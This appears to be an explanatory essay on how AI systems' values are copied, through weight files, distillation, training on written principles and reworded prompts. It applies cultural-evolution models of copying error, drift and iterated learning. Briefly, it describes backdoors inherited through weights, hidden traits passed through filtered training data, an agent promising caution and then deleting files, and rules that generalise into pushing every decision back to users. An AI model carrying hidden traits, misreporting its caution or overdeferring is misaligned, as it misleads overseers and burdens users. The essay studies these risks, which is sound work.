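# Copying fidelity in AI value inheritance: exact weight copies and lossy text transmission

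## How an AI system's values are copied, and what counts as a faithful copy

An AI system's values are its lasting dispositions to prefer, pursue or refuse things across many situations. For example, a coding assistant has a value in this sense if it asks before deleting a file, whoever the user is and whatever the project. Values can pass from one system to another when developers duplicate a model, train a new model on an old one's output, or train a model on documents they have written about how it should behave. They can also pass through the instructions and notes that AI systems write for each other. Each transmission from a source to a receiver is one generation, and transmission fidelity is how closely the receiver's resulting values match the source's.

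The study of cultural evolution asks how skills, stories and customs change as people learn them from one another. It has a good deal of theory about copying error, which is any unintended difference that copying introduces between the source and the copy. Most of that theory assumes that some error is unavoidable, which is reasonable for people. Computers, however, can copy a file with no error, while a rule that one language model summarises for another may change a great deal. In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues define machine culture as culture that machines mediate or generate, and argue that intelligent machines are changing how cultural variants arise, how they are passed on and which of them survive.

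### Weights, prompts, context and memory

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a neural network, which is a very long calculation that turns input text into output text. Its weights are the stored numbers that determine how the network responds to an input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting the weights on the basis of examples. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, and it changes some or all of the weights. A model's disposition about deleting files, for example, depends on many weights at once, so a developer cannot simply look it up in the weight file.

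A prompt is the text a model receives as input. Developers usually add a system prompt, a set of higher-priority instructions that the user typically does not see. Both are part of the context, which *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) defines as all the text available to the model at one step, including earlier conversation, retrieved documents and tool output. Context is temporary, and a new conversation starts without the old one unless something has saved it. Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a file system, often keep notes outside the context and reload them when needed. *From Deliberately Constructed Systemic Representations of the World of Activity to Dialogue* (2026) distinguishes this kind of retrievable memory from both the current context and knowledge in the weights.

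Training may build the rule "ask before deleting anything" into a model's weights. The rule may instead be one line in a system prompt or memory file, in which case the weights need only a general readiness to follow instructions. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same boundary. It defines a model as trained parameters and architecture (the layout of the network), and a system as the model plus other components, such as the interface that handles inputs and outputs. Strictly speaking, a line in a prompt is not yet a value, since the disposition lasts only while the text is in the model's context. But the user sees the same behaviour either way, and text is one of the main ways values are passed on.

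### Four routes from one system to another

The simplest way to copy an AI system's values is to duplicate its weight file. An operator copies billions of numbers from one disk to another, and a checksum, a short code computed from the whole file, reveals whether any of them changed. If training built the deletion rule into the weights, the duplicate has it at exactly the same strength, along with everything else in the weights. *Inherited Weights* (2026) lists what a model takes over from the ancestor whose weights it starts from, including knowledge, associations, cultural defaults, opinions and possibly backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off), and notes that relabelling the model changes none of this. Errors can enter through damage in transfer, which the checksum catches, or through a change of format that rounds the numbers. Even a perfect copy of the weights will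 lack the rule if it was in the system prompt instead.

Distillation is training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes an experimental version. The experimenters prompt the teacher to have some trait, such as a love of owls, and collect its answers on unrelated matters, such as number sequences. They discard any answer that refers to the trait, then fine-tune the student on the rest. The student and teacher start from the same original model.

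For the deletion rule, the teacher would be an agent that asks before deleting, and the training data would be records of its work. If few of the recorded tasks involve deletion, the data will contain few examples of the rule, and may by chance contain none. A filter that keeps only finished tasks could discard the records in which the agent stopped to ask. The student may also generalise wrongly, and ask before every command or only before deleting whole folders. Distillation can also transfer traits unintentionally. *Imprinting* (2026) describes how a teacher's leaning towards safety or pragmatism can shift the behaviour of students from other model families, even though the students train only on ordinary task answers that passed a correctness check.

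A developer can also write the value down and train the model on the document. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does this with a constitution, a long description of the character and conduct it intends for Claude. According to Fortune (2026), the model uses the constitution's principles during training to critique and revise its own responses. If such a document contained the deletion rule, the wording could already be off, since "anything" includes temporary files that no user wants to hear about. The model could then misapply the rule when it revises its responses. Even if it applied the rule well, the training could generalise in a way that nobody chose. *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the document. Its example is a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional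 topics, which could generalise into caring more about covering oneself than about the person in the conversation. A rule about asking permission could plausibly generalise into a habit of pushing every decision back to the user.

The remaining route is to pass on text without any training. Software can copy the text verbatim, as when a new agent starts from the same system prompt as the old one, or a model can rewrite it. Agents rewrite their own history in compaction, which replaces older material with a shorter summary so that the agent can keep working. "Ask before deleting anything" might become "be careful when deleting", and after another rewrite "the user prefers a careful approach", which gives the receiver no particular reason to stop and ask. Verbatim copying avoids this, but the receiver may still respond differently to the same words if it is a different model or has conflicting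 instructions in its context.

A value can be copied by more than one route in sequence. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trains the effect of system prompts into a model's weights, using prompts for answering medical questions and for judging whether a statement violates safety standards. Those prompts are task instructions, not values, but a deletion rule could move the same way, from a prompt into the weights and then by file copy to a thousand machines. Any error that training introduced into the rule would be copied exactly to every machine.

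Scott-Phillips distinguishes replication, which reproduces the item itself, from reconstruction, in which each receiver builds the item anew, and argues that human culture normally spreads by reconstruction. Duplicating a file or copying text verbatim is replication. Training on outputs looks much more like reconstruction. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) classes it as social learning because the learner uses its own learning machinery to rebuild a competence from another's behaviour. Training on a document and paraphrasing also seem closer to reconstruction. Faithful copying explains why a value stays stable under replication, but something else has to explain why receivers who rebuild a value keep arriving at the same result.

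### Why fidelity needs a stated measure

Cultural evolutionists rely heavily on the term "fidelity", but Charbonneau (2020) argues in *Understanding Cultural Fidelity* that their standard definitions of it are circular. Laland defines fidelity as the accuracy with which learned information passes between individuals. Muthukrishna and Henrich define it as the fidelity with which individuals can copy ideas, values, practices and so on. Neither definition provides a way to test whether a copy is faithful, because "accuracy" and "copy" are near synonyms of "fidelity". The criticism seems right, and it would apply equally to a developer who announced that a new model had faithfully kept the old one's values without explaining what "faithfully" meant.

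Charbonneau distinguishes three concepts of fidelity. Episodic fidelity is the similarity between source and copy in a single act of transmission. Propensity fidelity is the tendency of a mechanism, such as imitation, to produce similar copies. Generalized fidelity would be one overall score for a mechanism or a species, regardless of what it transmits. Charbonneau accepts the first two concepts but rejects the third in its current form. Any two things are alike in endless ways, so measuring fidelity requires choosing which similarities count. Two pots may be alike in everything that matters for carrying water but have completely different decoration. An archaeologist who studies transport would call the copying faithful and one who studies style would not, but they would not be contradicting each other. The scores also lack a common scale, since typing errors in a word can't be converted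 into degrees of angle in an arrowhead.

Whether a copy counts as faithful also depends on how finely the observer sorts the variants, which is called the grain of description. Charbonneau and Bourrat (2021), in *Fidelity and the grain problem in cultural evolution*, illustrate this with a hypothetical set of imperfect copies. The chance that a copy matches its source is 0.33 if the observer sorts the copies into five classes, 0.68 if the same copies are sorted into three, and 0.95 if only the presence of the trait counts. They conclude that a claim about fidelity is complete only if it names both the trait and the grain of description.

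Whether a copy counts as faithful depends on how specifically the trait is described. If an agent writes "I will be careful with your files" and then deletes them, it has kept the trait described as "shows some caution about deletion" but lost the one described as "asks first". Charbonneau and Bourrat accuse the defenders of memes, supposed units of culture that replicate as genes do, of switching to a broader description whenever copies differ, so that lasagne and ravioli both count as faithful copies of "pasta". Anyone who tests the values of AI systems could do the same without noticing. Testers can guard against this by choosing how specific the description will be before they look at the results.

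### Same bits, same wording, same behaviour

Three measures of copying fidelity cover most cases for AI systems. "Same bits" means two weight files are identical, number for number. "Same wording" means two texts are identical, character for character. Edit distance is a graded version of this measure, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. "Same behaviour" means two systems respond alike in a stated set of test situations. A copy can easily pass one measure and fail another, as happens with some variants of the deletion rule.

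| What happens | Same bits in the weights? | Same wording of the rule? | Same behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weight file moves intact, but the system prompt that held the rule stays behind | Yes | No, the text is missing | Probably not |
| An operator rounds weights that hold the rule | No | No text involved | Needs a test |
| A different model receives the rule verbatim | No | Yes | Depends on the receiving model |
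| The same model receives "get confirmation before you remove a file" | Yes | No | Probably for files, less surely for database records |
| A student trains on records of an agent that asks first | No | No text involved | Perhaps, in situations like those in the records |

Identical bits are the strictest of these standards. Charbonneau and Bourrat point out that fidelity at a fine grain guarantees fidelity at any coarser grain, but not the reverse. A potter who passes on the exact shade carnelian also passes on red, but one who passes on red may lose the shade. Likewise, two identical weight files give the same probabilities for every possible response when run with the same software, settings and input. The bases of DNA provide a similar natural grain for comparing copies of genes.

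Human culture has no such unit, and because mental representations are private, researchers must use people's behavior to infer what they have learned. Charbonneau allows that direct access to those representations, together with a common metric, might one day make a general notion of fidelity workable. An AI system's weights provide the access but not the metric. Anyone who has two weight files can compare every number in them, but the size of the numerical difference does not show how much the two systems' values differ.

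Users encounter a model's behaviour, but a faithful copy of behaviour is harder to certify than an exact copy of the weights, because a test covers only the situations in it. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), eight teacher models whose training differed only in the random seed all scored a perfect 1.00 for expressing a trait. Yet the share of their output that survived a filter, and so could be used to train a student, ranged from about 1.5% to 96.5%. Models that were equally good copies by the behavioural score were therefore very unequal sources for the next generation. Models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same system may ask before deleting in one run and not in the next. A fair comparison needs many runs of the source and the copy, plus a comparison of the source with itself to measure how much its behaviour varies between runs.

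### Change during copying and change after it

If a copy matches its source on the first day but differs from it a month later, copying error did not cause the difference. Weights normally stay fixed while a model is in use, so if after a week of work a duplicated agent stops asking before it deletes things, the likely cause is its context or memory. Perhaps a user told it to stop asking and it made a note. A developer may also have fine-tuned it in the meantime. To separate copying error from later learning, an experimenter has to test the copy before it does any work and again afterwards.

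Training can be part of the copying process or a change made after it. When a developer trains a student model on a teacher's outputs, the training is how the values are copied, so any unintended difference it produces is a copying error. When a developer duplicates a model's file and then fine-tunes the duplicate for a new job, the copying is finished before the fine-tuning begins, so any effect on the deletion rule is a later change. Deliberate changes aren't copying errors either. If a company removes the rule from its document because users found it tiresome, it has revised the value.

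A faithful copy can also become outdated when circumstances change. Le distinguishes a degraded copy of something still true from a faithful copy of something no longer true. Le's experiments concern words and facts, but the distinction applies well enough to values. "Ask before deleting anything" is a sensible rule on a machine where deletion is permanent, but mostly a nuisance on one that keeps every old version. More exact copying doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, since every generation then inherits the outdated rule intact.

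## What cultural evolution models predict about copying error

Researchers in cultural evolution use mathematical models, many adapted from genetics, to predict what happens to a trait after many rounds of copying. Six predictions from these models bear on how AI systems inherit values. Each depends on an assumption about copying error, and several change qualitatively when the error rate is exactly zero, as it can be when a computer copies a file. The models describe animal skills, self-copying molecules, stone tools and guesses about probabilities, so applying them to an AI system's values is an analogy.

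### 1. A trait learned from one parent dies out

Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010), in *One cultural parent makes no culture*, consider a trait that an individual either has or lacks, such as the skill of fishing for termites. In their simplest model, every member of a new generation picks one random member of the previous generation, its cultural parent, and tries once to learn the trait. If the parent has the trait, the attempt succeeds with probability p, which is the transmission fidelity. In a very large population where a share x₀ starts with the trait, the share after t generations is:

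xₜ = x₀ × pᵗ

The share keeps falling because learners can fail to pick up the trait from a parent who has it but can't gain it from a parent who lacks it. At a fidelity of 0.9, the share halves in 6.6 generations. This takes 69 generations at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999, so each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the trait last about ten times as long. Repeated attempts to learn from the same parent have the same effect as higher fidelity. With three attempts at 0.9, a learner succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.1³, or 0.999, so the share still falls, but more slowly.

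Enquist and colleagues "consider perfect social learning to be unrealistic" and therefore set p below 1. They accept that the conclusion would fail if everybody always copied perfectly. The assumption is fair for animals. Biologists rank birdsong among the most faithfully copied animal traditions, yet it has an error rate of 15–25% per generation, even after many lessons from several tutors.

If p is exactly 1, the formula reduces to xₜ = x₀, so the trait neither declines nor spreads. A trait that 3% of the population has at the start will still be at 3% a thousand generations later, unless something other than copying changes its frequency.

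Two other forces could offset the losses when p is below 1. Carriers might live longer and so serve as parents to more learners, or some individuals who fail to learn the trait from others might discover it themselves. Enquist and colleagues calculate how strong each force would have to be at a fidelity of 0.9, and their formulas also apply to higher fidelities.

| Fidelity p | Generations until half the carriers are gone | Extra survival time that lets the trait persist | Rate of independent discovery that keeps the trait at 90% |
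|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | More than 11% | 47% |
| 0.99 | 69 | More than 1% | 8.3% |
| 0.999 | 693 | More than 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 1 | No decline | None | None, if it starts at 90% |

At a copying fidelity of 0.9, neither a survival advantage nor individual discovery seems to help much. Survival advantages as large as the model requires are rare in nature, and a trait that 47% of individuals could discover alone barely needs social learning. At 0.999 the requirements are modest, so learning from one parent can sustain a trait without perfect copying if a weak force also favours the trait.

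Learners can also consult more than one parent. If each learner makes n attempts, each with a different random parent, the share changes from one generation to the next as follows:

xₜ₊₁ = 1 − (1 − p × xₜ)ⁿ

The trait persists if p × n is greater than 1. When the trait is rare, each carrier is a parent to n learners on average and passes the trait to a fraction p of them, so it leaves p × n new carriers. Learning from more parents can therefore make up for very poor copying. With two parents, any fidelity above 0.5 is enough for the trait to persist, and a fidelity of 0.9 holds it at about 99% of the population. With ten parents, a fidelity of only 0.23 holds it at 90%.

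A duplicated weight file has only one parent, so redundancy can't compensate for copying errors. With perfect fidelity (p = 1) and one parent (n = 1), the product pn is 1, the boundary at which a trait neither spreads nor fades. Like any measure of fidelity, p depends on how specifically the observer describes the trait.

### 2. Above a threshold error rate, selection cannot preserve a long message

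The error threshold comes from research on the origin of life. In 1971 Manfred Eigen studied how mutation and selection together shape a population of long self-copying sequences, such as strands of RNA. Suppose that one sequence, the master sequence, copies itself σ times as fast as any other. This ratio is its superiority. The sequence has N units, and copying gets each unit right with probability q, so a whole copy is correct with probability qᴺ. Takeuchi, Poorthuis and Hogeweg (2005), in *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution*, give a condition for the master's survival. If every error does harm, it comes down to:

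σ × qᴺ > 1

In other words, the master has to make correct copies of itself faster than its rivals make copies of themselves. Taking logarithms gives the greatest length that selection can preserve:

N_max = ln σ ÷ (−ln q) ≈ ln σ ÷ (1 − q)

If a sequence copies itself twice as fast as its rivals (a superiority of 2) and the error rate is 0.01 per unit, the limit is about 69 units. At that length, about half of the copies have no errors, because 0.99^69 is about 0.5, and that is just enough for the sequence to keep up with its rivals. The same calculation gives a trait copied at fidelity 0.99 a half-life of about 69 rounds of copying.

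Better copying raises the limit much more efficiently than stronger selection does. Cutting the error rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the limit from 69 units to 693. At the old error rate, the master would need a superiority of about 1,000 to reach the same limit. *Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes* points out that the superiority a message needs grows exponentially with its length if the error rate per unit stays the same. A message of 1,000 units at an error rate of 0.01 would need a superiority of about 23,000.

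Without selection, σ is 1 and ln σ is 0, so the greatest safe length is 0 however rare the errors are. In *Quasispecies Made Simple*, Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005) explain the role of selection with two types. They multiply each type's fitness by the fraction of its offspring that escape mutation and call the result its replacement rate. In one example, the types have fitnesses of 3 and 2, but the fitter type mutates twice as often. When 50% of the fitter type's offspring and 25% of the other's have mutations, both types have a replacement rate of 1.5. At any higher mutation rate, the fitter type disappears.

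Bull and colleagues stress that a population can cross the error threshold without dying out, because a less fit type that tolerates mutation better can take over. Something similar could happen to instructions that agents keep rewording for each other. A vague rule such as "be careful" might outlast a precise one, because almost any rewording of it is still a version of the same rule.

Eigen's result led to a puzzle. According to *RNA World Modeling*, Maynard Smith estimated that early RNA copied without enzymes could reach only about 100 units, assuming a fidelity of up to 0.99 per unit. More accurate copying would have required enzymes, but a molecule that encoded them would have exceeded that length. A computer avoids this problem when it copies a file, because the program that checks the copy is separate from the file and does not depend on the file being correct.

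The sharpness of the threshold depends on the fitness landscape, which assigns a copying rate to every possible sequence. The simple formula assumes a single-peak landscape, where one sequence has a high copying rate and all others share the same lower rate. *Linear algebra of the permutation invariant Crow-Kimura model of prebiotic evolution* (2013) gives an example of a landscape without a sharp transition, in which each additional difference from a reference sequence changes fitness by the same amount.

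On a rugged landscape, which has many peaks and valleys, a population that makes too many errors may move to another peak and keep some of its information. Solé and De Domenico (2025) conclude in *Bifurcations and Phase Transitions in the Origins of Life* that the threshold may then blur into a gradual transition. They add that mutation rates can evolve, whereas the simple model holds them fixed. A rule for an AI agent probably has a rugged landscape too, since several wordings may work well and those in between may not.

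Harmless errors raise the length limit. If a fraction λ of single changes has no effect, Takeuchi and colleagues replace q in the length formula with q + (1 − q)λ. With λ at 0.4, the limit in the earlier example rises from 69 units to 115. They tested the theory by simulating a population of 10,000 RNA molecules, each 76 units long, in which molecules that folded into the right shape copied themselves ten times as fast as the others. The formula predicted a threshold error rate of 0.05, and the simulated threshold was between 0.045 and 0.048. They attribute the small gap to the finite population, which the formula ignores. The agreement is good evidence for the mathematics, but it can't be used to estimate λ or σ for a value written in English. Even the unit of length is uncertain for such a value, since it could be a word, a clause or a whole instruction.

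When the error rate is zero, there is no limit on length. Solé and De Domenico derive the master's share of the population on a single-peak landscape. With a superiority of 2, the share is 1 − 2μ, where μ is the chance that a copy contains any error. The master makes up 80% of the population at μ = 0.1 and none of it at μ = 0.5. At μ = 0 it makes up the whole population, leaving no variation for selection to act on. *Molecular evolution between chemistry and biology* likewise describes the error-free population as consisting only of the fittest type. If the types copy themselves equally fast, exact copying preserves the initial mixture.

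### 3. Small unbiased errors make lineages spread apart

Many traits are a matter of degree. An agent might ask before 90% of deletions or before 85% of them, and copying could shift the figure slightly each time. The archaeologists Eerkens and Lipo studied this kind of change in the sizes of tools and called their model of it the accumulated copying error model. Two lines that differ in length by less than about 3% usually look the same to people, so a toolmaker who tries to copy a tool exactly will make small errors without noticing. The next toolmaker will copy those errors and add new ones.

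Kempe, Lycett and Mesoudi (2012), in *An Experimental Test of the Accumulated Copying Error Model of Cultural Mutation*, put the model into mathematical form. Each copier multiplies the size of the previous tool by a random factor that averages 1 and has a standard deviation s. If many separate chains start from size x₀, their average stays at x₀, but the variance between them after t generations is:

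x₀² × [(1 + s²)ᵗ − 1] ≈ x₀² × s² × t, when s² × t is small

The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical chain has moved, is the square root of the variance, or about x₀ × s × √t. Because errors in opposite directions partly cancel, it grows only with the square root of the number of generations, so it doubles when that number quadruples.

Kempe and colleagues arranged 200 people in 20 transmission chains of ten. Each person saw a picture of a stone handaxe on an iPad and resized a second picture to match it. The result became the model for the next person. The second picture started out larger than the target in half of the chains and smaller in the other half. The standard deviation of the copying errors was 0.0343 overall, close to the 3% that Eerkens and Lipo had assumed.

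The spread between chains grew about as the model predicted, although ten chains per condition is a weak test of the exact curve. The average size matched the prediction less well. When people had to shrink the picture, they tended to leave it slightly too large, and the average rose over the generations. In the long run, such a bias matters much more than random error. After 100 generations, random errors of 1% spread the chains by about 10%, but a consistent upward bias of 1% multiplies the size by 2.7.

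With the measured error, chains that start at 10 cm have a standard deviation of 1.1 cm after ten generations and 3.5 cm after 100. After 1,000 it is 15 cm, more than the square-root rule would give, because errors are proportional to size and a few chains grow very large. Real handaxes varied far less. Kempe and colleagues examined measurements of 2,601 handaxes from 21 sites, made by hominins over 1.2 million years. The standard deviation of their lengths was 30% of the average. In the model, copying error would produce more variation than that in fewer than 200 generations, or 4,000 years. To match the data over the full period, copiers would have had to be about 20 times as accurate as the people in the experiment.

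The most likely explanation is that something counteracted the copying errors in size. Handaxes had to fit the hand, and Kempe and colleagues suggest that toolmakers may have learned a good size from using the tools. A trait can therefore stay stable even when nobody copies it faithfully. Their experiment tested how well people judge size, which is very different from an AI system's values, but the arithmetic applies to any quantity that accumulates small proportional errors.

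If the copying error s is zero, the variance stays at zero and every chain remains identical to its starting point. With a tiny error, such as an s of 0.001, chains stay close to their starting point only for a while. The spread reaches 1% after 100 generations and 10% after 10,000.

### 4. Chains of Bayesian learners converge on their prior

A receiver that learns from examples also brings its own expectations. An idealised Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability before the learner sees any data, and then updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule. In 2007 Griffiths and Kalish analysed chains of such learners. Each learner sees data that the previous one produced, picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its updated probability, and produces data for the next. They proved that if all learners have the same prior, the chain generally converges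 on it, so the probability that a late learner holds a given hypothesis equals that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever the first learner believed.

The core of the proof is short. If the current learner holds hypothesis h, the chance that the next one adopts h′ is:

P(h → h′) = sum over all possible data d of P(h′ | d) × P(d | h)

Suppose the probability of each hypothesis h in some generation equals its prior. Averaging P(d | h) over the hypotheses then gives P(d), the overall probability of the data, and averaging P(h′ | d) over the data gives the prior probability of h′. The next generation therefore has the same distribution. As long as the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other, its distribution converges to the prior from every starting point.

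Suppose a rule has two versions, "ask before deleting anything" and "ask before deleting a folder". Learners give the broad version a prior probability of 0.2 and the narrow one 0.8. Each learner passes on one example of its behaviour, with a 10% chance of a copying error that makes the example point to the wrong version. If the first learner holds the broad version, the chance that a learner still holds it is 63% after one generation, 43% after two and 23% after five, and it then settles at 20%. The gap between this chance and the prior halves every 1.1 generations.

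With e at 0.01, the distance halves every 11 generations, and with e at 0.001, it halves every 111. Better copying delays convergence on the prior, but the chain still ends at 20% in both cases.

When e is exactly zero, the example always identifies the right version, so every learner adopts it regardless of the prior, and the broad rule survives forever. Convergence on the prior therefore requires some ambiguity in the data each learner receives. Accurate data can still be ambiguous, because a few examples can fit more than one rule.

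The result also depends on how learners choose. If they always adopt the most probable hypothesis instead of picking in proportion to probability, the same example with e at 0.1 settles at an even split. If the prior for the broad version is 0.05 instead of 0.2, one example never persuades such a learner to adopt it, and the broad version disappears after one generation. Real language models may not follow either rule exactly. These results are still a good reason to ask what any AI system that learns a value from limited material would have done without that material.

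Learners can escape this outcome by passing on their beliefs instead of examples. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman, 2025) describes posterior passing, in which each learner hands its full updated probabilities to the next one to use as a prior. If each learner also makes its own observations of the world, the chain behaves like a single learner that has seen all the evidence from every generation. Unlike the chain that Griffiths and Kalish studied, this one loses nothing in the handover and keeps receiving new information from outside.

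### 5. Higher fidelity promotes cumulative change

Cumulative change improves or elaborates on what earlier generations passed on. The psychologist Michael Tomasello argued that it depends on faithful transmission, which acts like a ratchet and keeps a population from losing earlier improvements. A trait has to last long enough for somebody to improve it or combine it with something else.

Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, tested the argument in a simulation. A group starts with two simple traits out of a possible ten and goes through 5,000 events. Each event is one of four kinds, with probabilities that add up to 1:

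- **Novel invention** introduces another of the ten simple traits.
- **Combination** joins two existing traits into a new one.
- **Modification** produces a new variant of an existing trait.
- **Loss** removes a trait, and less useful traits are more likely to go.

Lewis and Laland used the loss rate as a stand-in for copying fidelity, since faithful copying makes traits last longer. They varied it from 0.2 to 0.7 and, for each value, tested every possible set of rates for novel invention, combination and modification, from 0.1 upwards in steps of 0.1. They ran ten groups for each setting and combined measures such as the number, complexity and usefulness of traits into a single score for how cumulative each culture was. In separate regressions, the loss rate explained 75% of the variation in this score, the combination rate 30% and the modification rate 10%. Novel invention had no significant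 effect. Cumulative culture did not develop at loss rates above 0.5. A little developed at 0.5 and much more at 0.4, and at lower rates it seemed inevitable.

The threshold at exactly 0.5 results from how the model counts events. Three kinds of event add a trait and one removes a trait, so the number of traits grows on average only if the loss rate is below 0.5. The main simulations also tie the rates together, so less loss automatically means more creation. Lewis and Laland therefore ran a second set in which the rates varied independently. Loss was still the most important factor, although modification now had a larger effect than combination. The finding that loss matters most therefore seems robust within the model.

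The model also treats loss and modification as separate processes. When a group modifies a trait, the original can stay in the stock alongside the new variant. This describes a workshop that keeps an old design while trying out a new one fairly well, but it poorly describes a summary that replaces its source text. There, the same error destroys the old wording and creates a new one, so a lower error rate means less loss but also fewer new variants.

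Copying fidelity directly helps a population retain variants, but not generate them. A population that copies perfectly could still never improve because nobody in it tries anything new, while one full of new ideas could lose them all within a generation if it copies poorly. Copying errors can produce new variants, but so can deliberate changes and experience, neither of which requires unreliable copying.

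Lewis and Laland never simulated a zero rate for any of the model's four events (invention, combination, modification and loss). The model implies that without loss, the stock of traits would grow with every invention, combination or modification. If those rates were also zero, the group would keep its two original traits forever. Perfect retention also has a drawback. At low loss rates and high modification rates, the simulated groups accumulated many variants of little use because almost nothing removed them.

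Prystawski and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different model. Their learners estimate the probabilities of three outcomes, whose true values are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Each learner makes one observation, updates its belief and passes it on through a channel that carries a limited number of bits. The researchers computed the best possible channel for each limit and compared the learners' accuracy after 20 generations.

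Learners who inherited a belief through a channel of fewer than roughly six or seven bits did worse than learners who started from scratch. They treated the garbled belief as knowledge and needed many observations to correct it. With somewhat more bits, accuracy improved for a while and then leveled off. Above about nine bits, accuracy kept rising over the generations, and further bits made almost no difference. For this task, near-perfect copying was about as good as perfect copying, at least over 20 generations.

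They also prove a general limit on what a chain can learn. Its chance of identifying the truth depends on the smaller of two quantities, the information passed between learners and the information from prior knowledge and new observations. When communication is perfect, only prior knowledge and new observations limit progress, so a chain whose learners observe nothing new cannot learn anything new.

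Fidelity can also take time away from innovation. Nakata and Takezawa (2023), in *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution*, simulated agents that search a network for six goals, with much larger rewards for the more distant goals. Each agent has a fixed number of rounds, and spends some following a path that its teacher demonstrates and the rest exploring alone. More teaching makes the copy more faithful but leaves less time to find anything better.

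When agents had only ten rounds, more teaching led to higher rewards over the generations, and they did best with nine rounds of teaching and one of exploration. With 5,000 rounds, the relationship reversed, and agents that spent more than 70% of their time on teaching did worse than agents that learned entirely alone. Faithful transmission was therefore most valuable when a task was too hard for one individual to master in the time available.

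Nakata and Takezawa also simulated immortal agents that explored alone for thousands of generations and never lost what they had learned. These agents improved much faster at first, but on the harder tasks, chains of mortal agents with enough teaching could overtake them. Teachers who always demonstrated the best path they knew rarely produced cumulative change. Ordinary teachers wandered somewhat, and the researchers suggest that these detours encouraged students to explore. In this model, some variation in what teachers demonstrate is useful. The trade-off comes from the time that teaching takes, whereas duplicating a file takes almost no time away from anything else.

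High fidelity also makes it more worthwhile to learn from others. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) model brain evolution in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* and find that heavy reliance on social learning requires high fidelity relative to what individuals can work out alone. They also note that social learners need some initial knowledge to copy, which even perfect copying cannot supply.

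### 6. Finite populations lose diversity even under perfect copying

Chance can remove variants even if every copy is exact. In a population of 100 agents, some will happen to be copied several times and others not at all. If an agent that is never copied was the only one with a particular variant, that variant is lost. Geneticists call this drift, and unlike the drift of handaxe sizes, it happens without copying errors.

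The standard model comes from population genetics. A population always has N members, and each member of a new generation copies one random member of the previous generation. Let H be the probability that two different members, picked at random, have different variants. Two members of the new generation have the same parent with probability 1/N, in which case they are identical. Otherwise they differ exactly as often as two members of the previous generation did. Each generation therefore multiplies H by (1 − 1/N), and after t generations:

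Hₜ = H₀ × (1 − 1/N)ᵗ

This has the same form as the decay of a trait with one parent, with 1 − 1/N in place of p. A population of ten loses half its diversity in 6.6 generations, a population of 100 in 69, and a population of 1,000 in 693. Every finite population eventually loses all its diversity if nothing creates new variants.

Drift favours no variant, so if none has an advantage, the chance that one eventually takes over equals its starting share. For example, a variant that 30 of 100 agents have will take over 30% of the time. An individual population can change a great deal even though each variant's expected share stays the same. Similar sampling accidents can occur when developers train a model on a limited amount of another model's text, since rare items may be missing from it.

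Copying error can remove a trait from a population, but it also creates new variants. In a model by Enquist and colleagues where fidelity is below 1, any trait eventually disappears from a finite population, although this may take a very long time if the population is large. With perfect copying from one parent, the trait may instead spread to every member, after which copying can never remove it. Without errors, a population of 100 eventually becomes uniform. If one copy in 100 contains an error that produces an entirely new variant, the population instead settles at a level of variation where two random members differ about two-thirds of the time.

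This is the only one of the six predictions that already assumes perfect copying, so setting the error to zero leaves the formula unchanged. The outcome then depends on how many members serve as sources. A company with a thousand agents whose weights differ slightly could keep most of that diversity for hundreds of generations if each new agent copied a random old one. If the company instead starts all thousand replacements from a single file, the differences disappear in one generation, and exact copying will not restore them.

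## Copying a weight file: exact, rounded and fine-tuned copies

A weight file is a long string of bits (zeros and ones). A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each needs 16 trillion bits, or two terabytes. Faults can occur during storage or copying because cosmic rays flip bits in memory, disks wear out and networks lose parts of a transfer. Engineers have dealt with such faults for decades, and their methods work as well for weight files as for bank records.

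### Checksums, redundancy and error-correcting codes

An operator can check a copy by comparing its checksum, a short code calculated from the whole file, with the original's. A common type of checksum is 256 bits long, and changing one bit of the file changes about half of the checksum's bits. If damage is random, a damaged file has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of having the same checksum as the original. A checksum can't repair a damaged copy, but the operator can delete the copy and make another.

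Repairing errors requires redundancy, and the simplest method is to store every bit three times and use the majority value. If each stored bit has a 0.001 chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong about three times in a million (3 × 0.001²). With five copies of each bit, it is wrong about once in a hundred million (10 × 0.001³).

Error-correcting codes need less storage. The Hamming code, for example, adds three check bits to every four data bits. Each check bit records whether a group of three data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The groups are bits 1, 2 and 4, bits 1, 3 and 4, and bits 2, 3 and 4. If data bit 1 flips, the first two checks fail and the third passes, and no other single error gives that pattern. The computer can therefore tell which bit is wrong and flip it back. The code uses 7 bits for every 4 bits of data, whereas storing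 everything three times uses 12.

These methods work because bits are discrete. A stored 1 whose electrical charge has weakened slightly still reads as a 1, and the computer writes it to the next disk at full strength. Handaxe makers had no comparable way to round a slightly long axe back to the right length, so their small errors could build up.

### A thousand copies of a trillion weights

Suppose each bit has a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of changing during a copy without anybody noticing. This rate is an assumption for the sake of the example, not a measurement. Suppose also that an operator makes a thousand copies in series, each from the one before. The expected number of errors in the last file is:

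10¹² weights × 16 bits × 10⁻¹⁸ errors per bit per copy × 1,000 copies = 0.016

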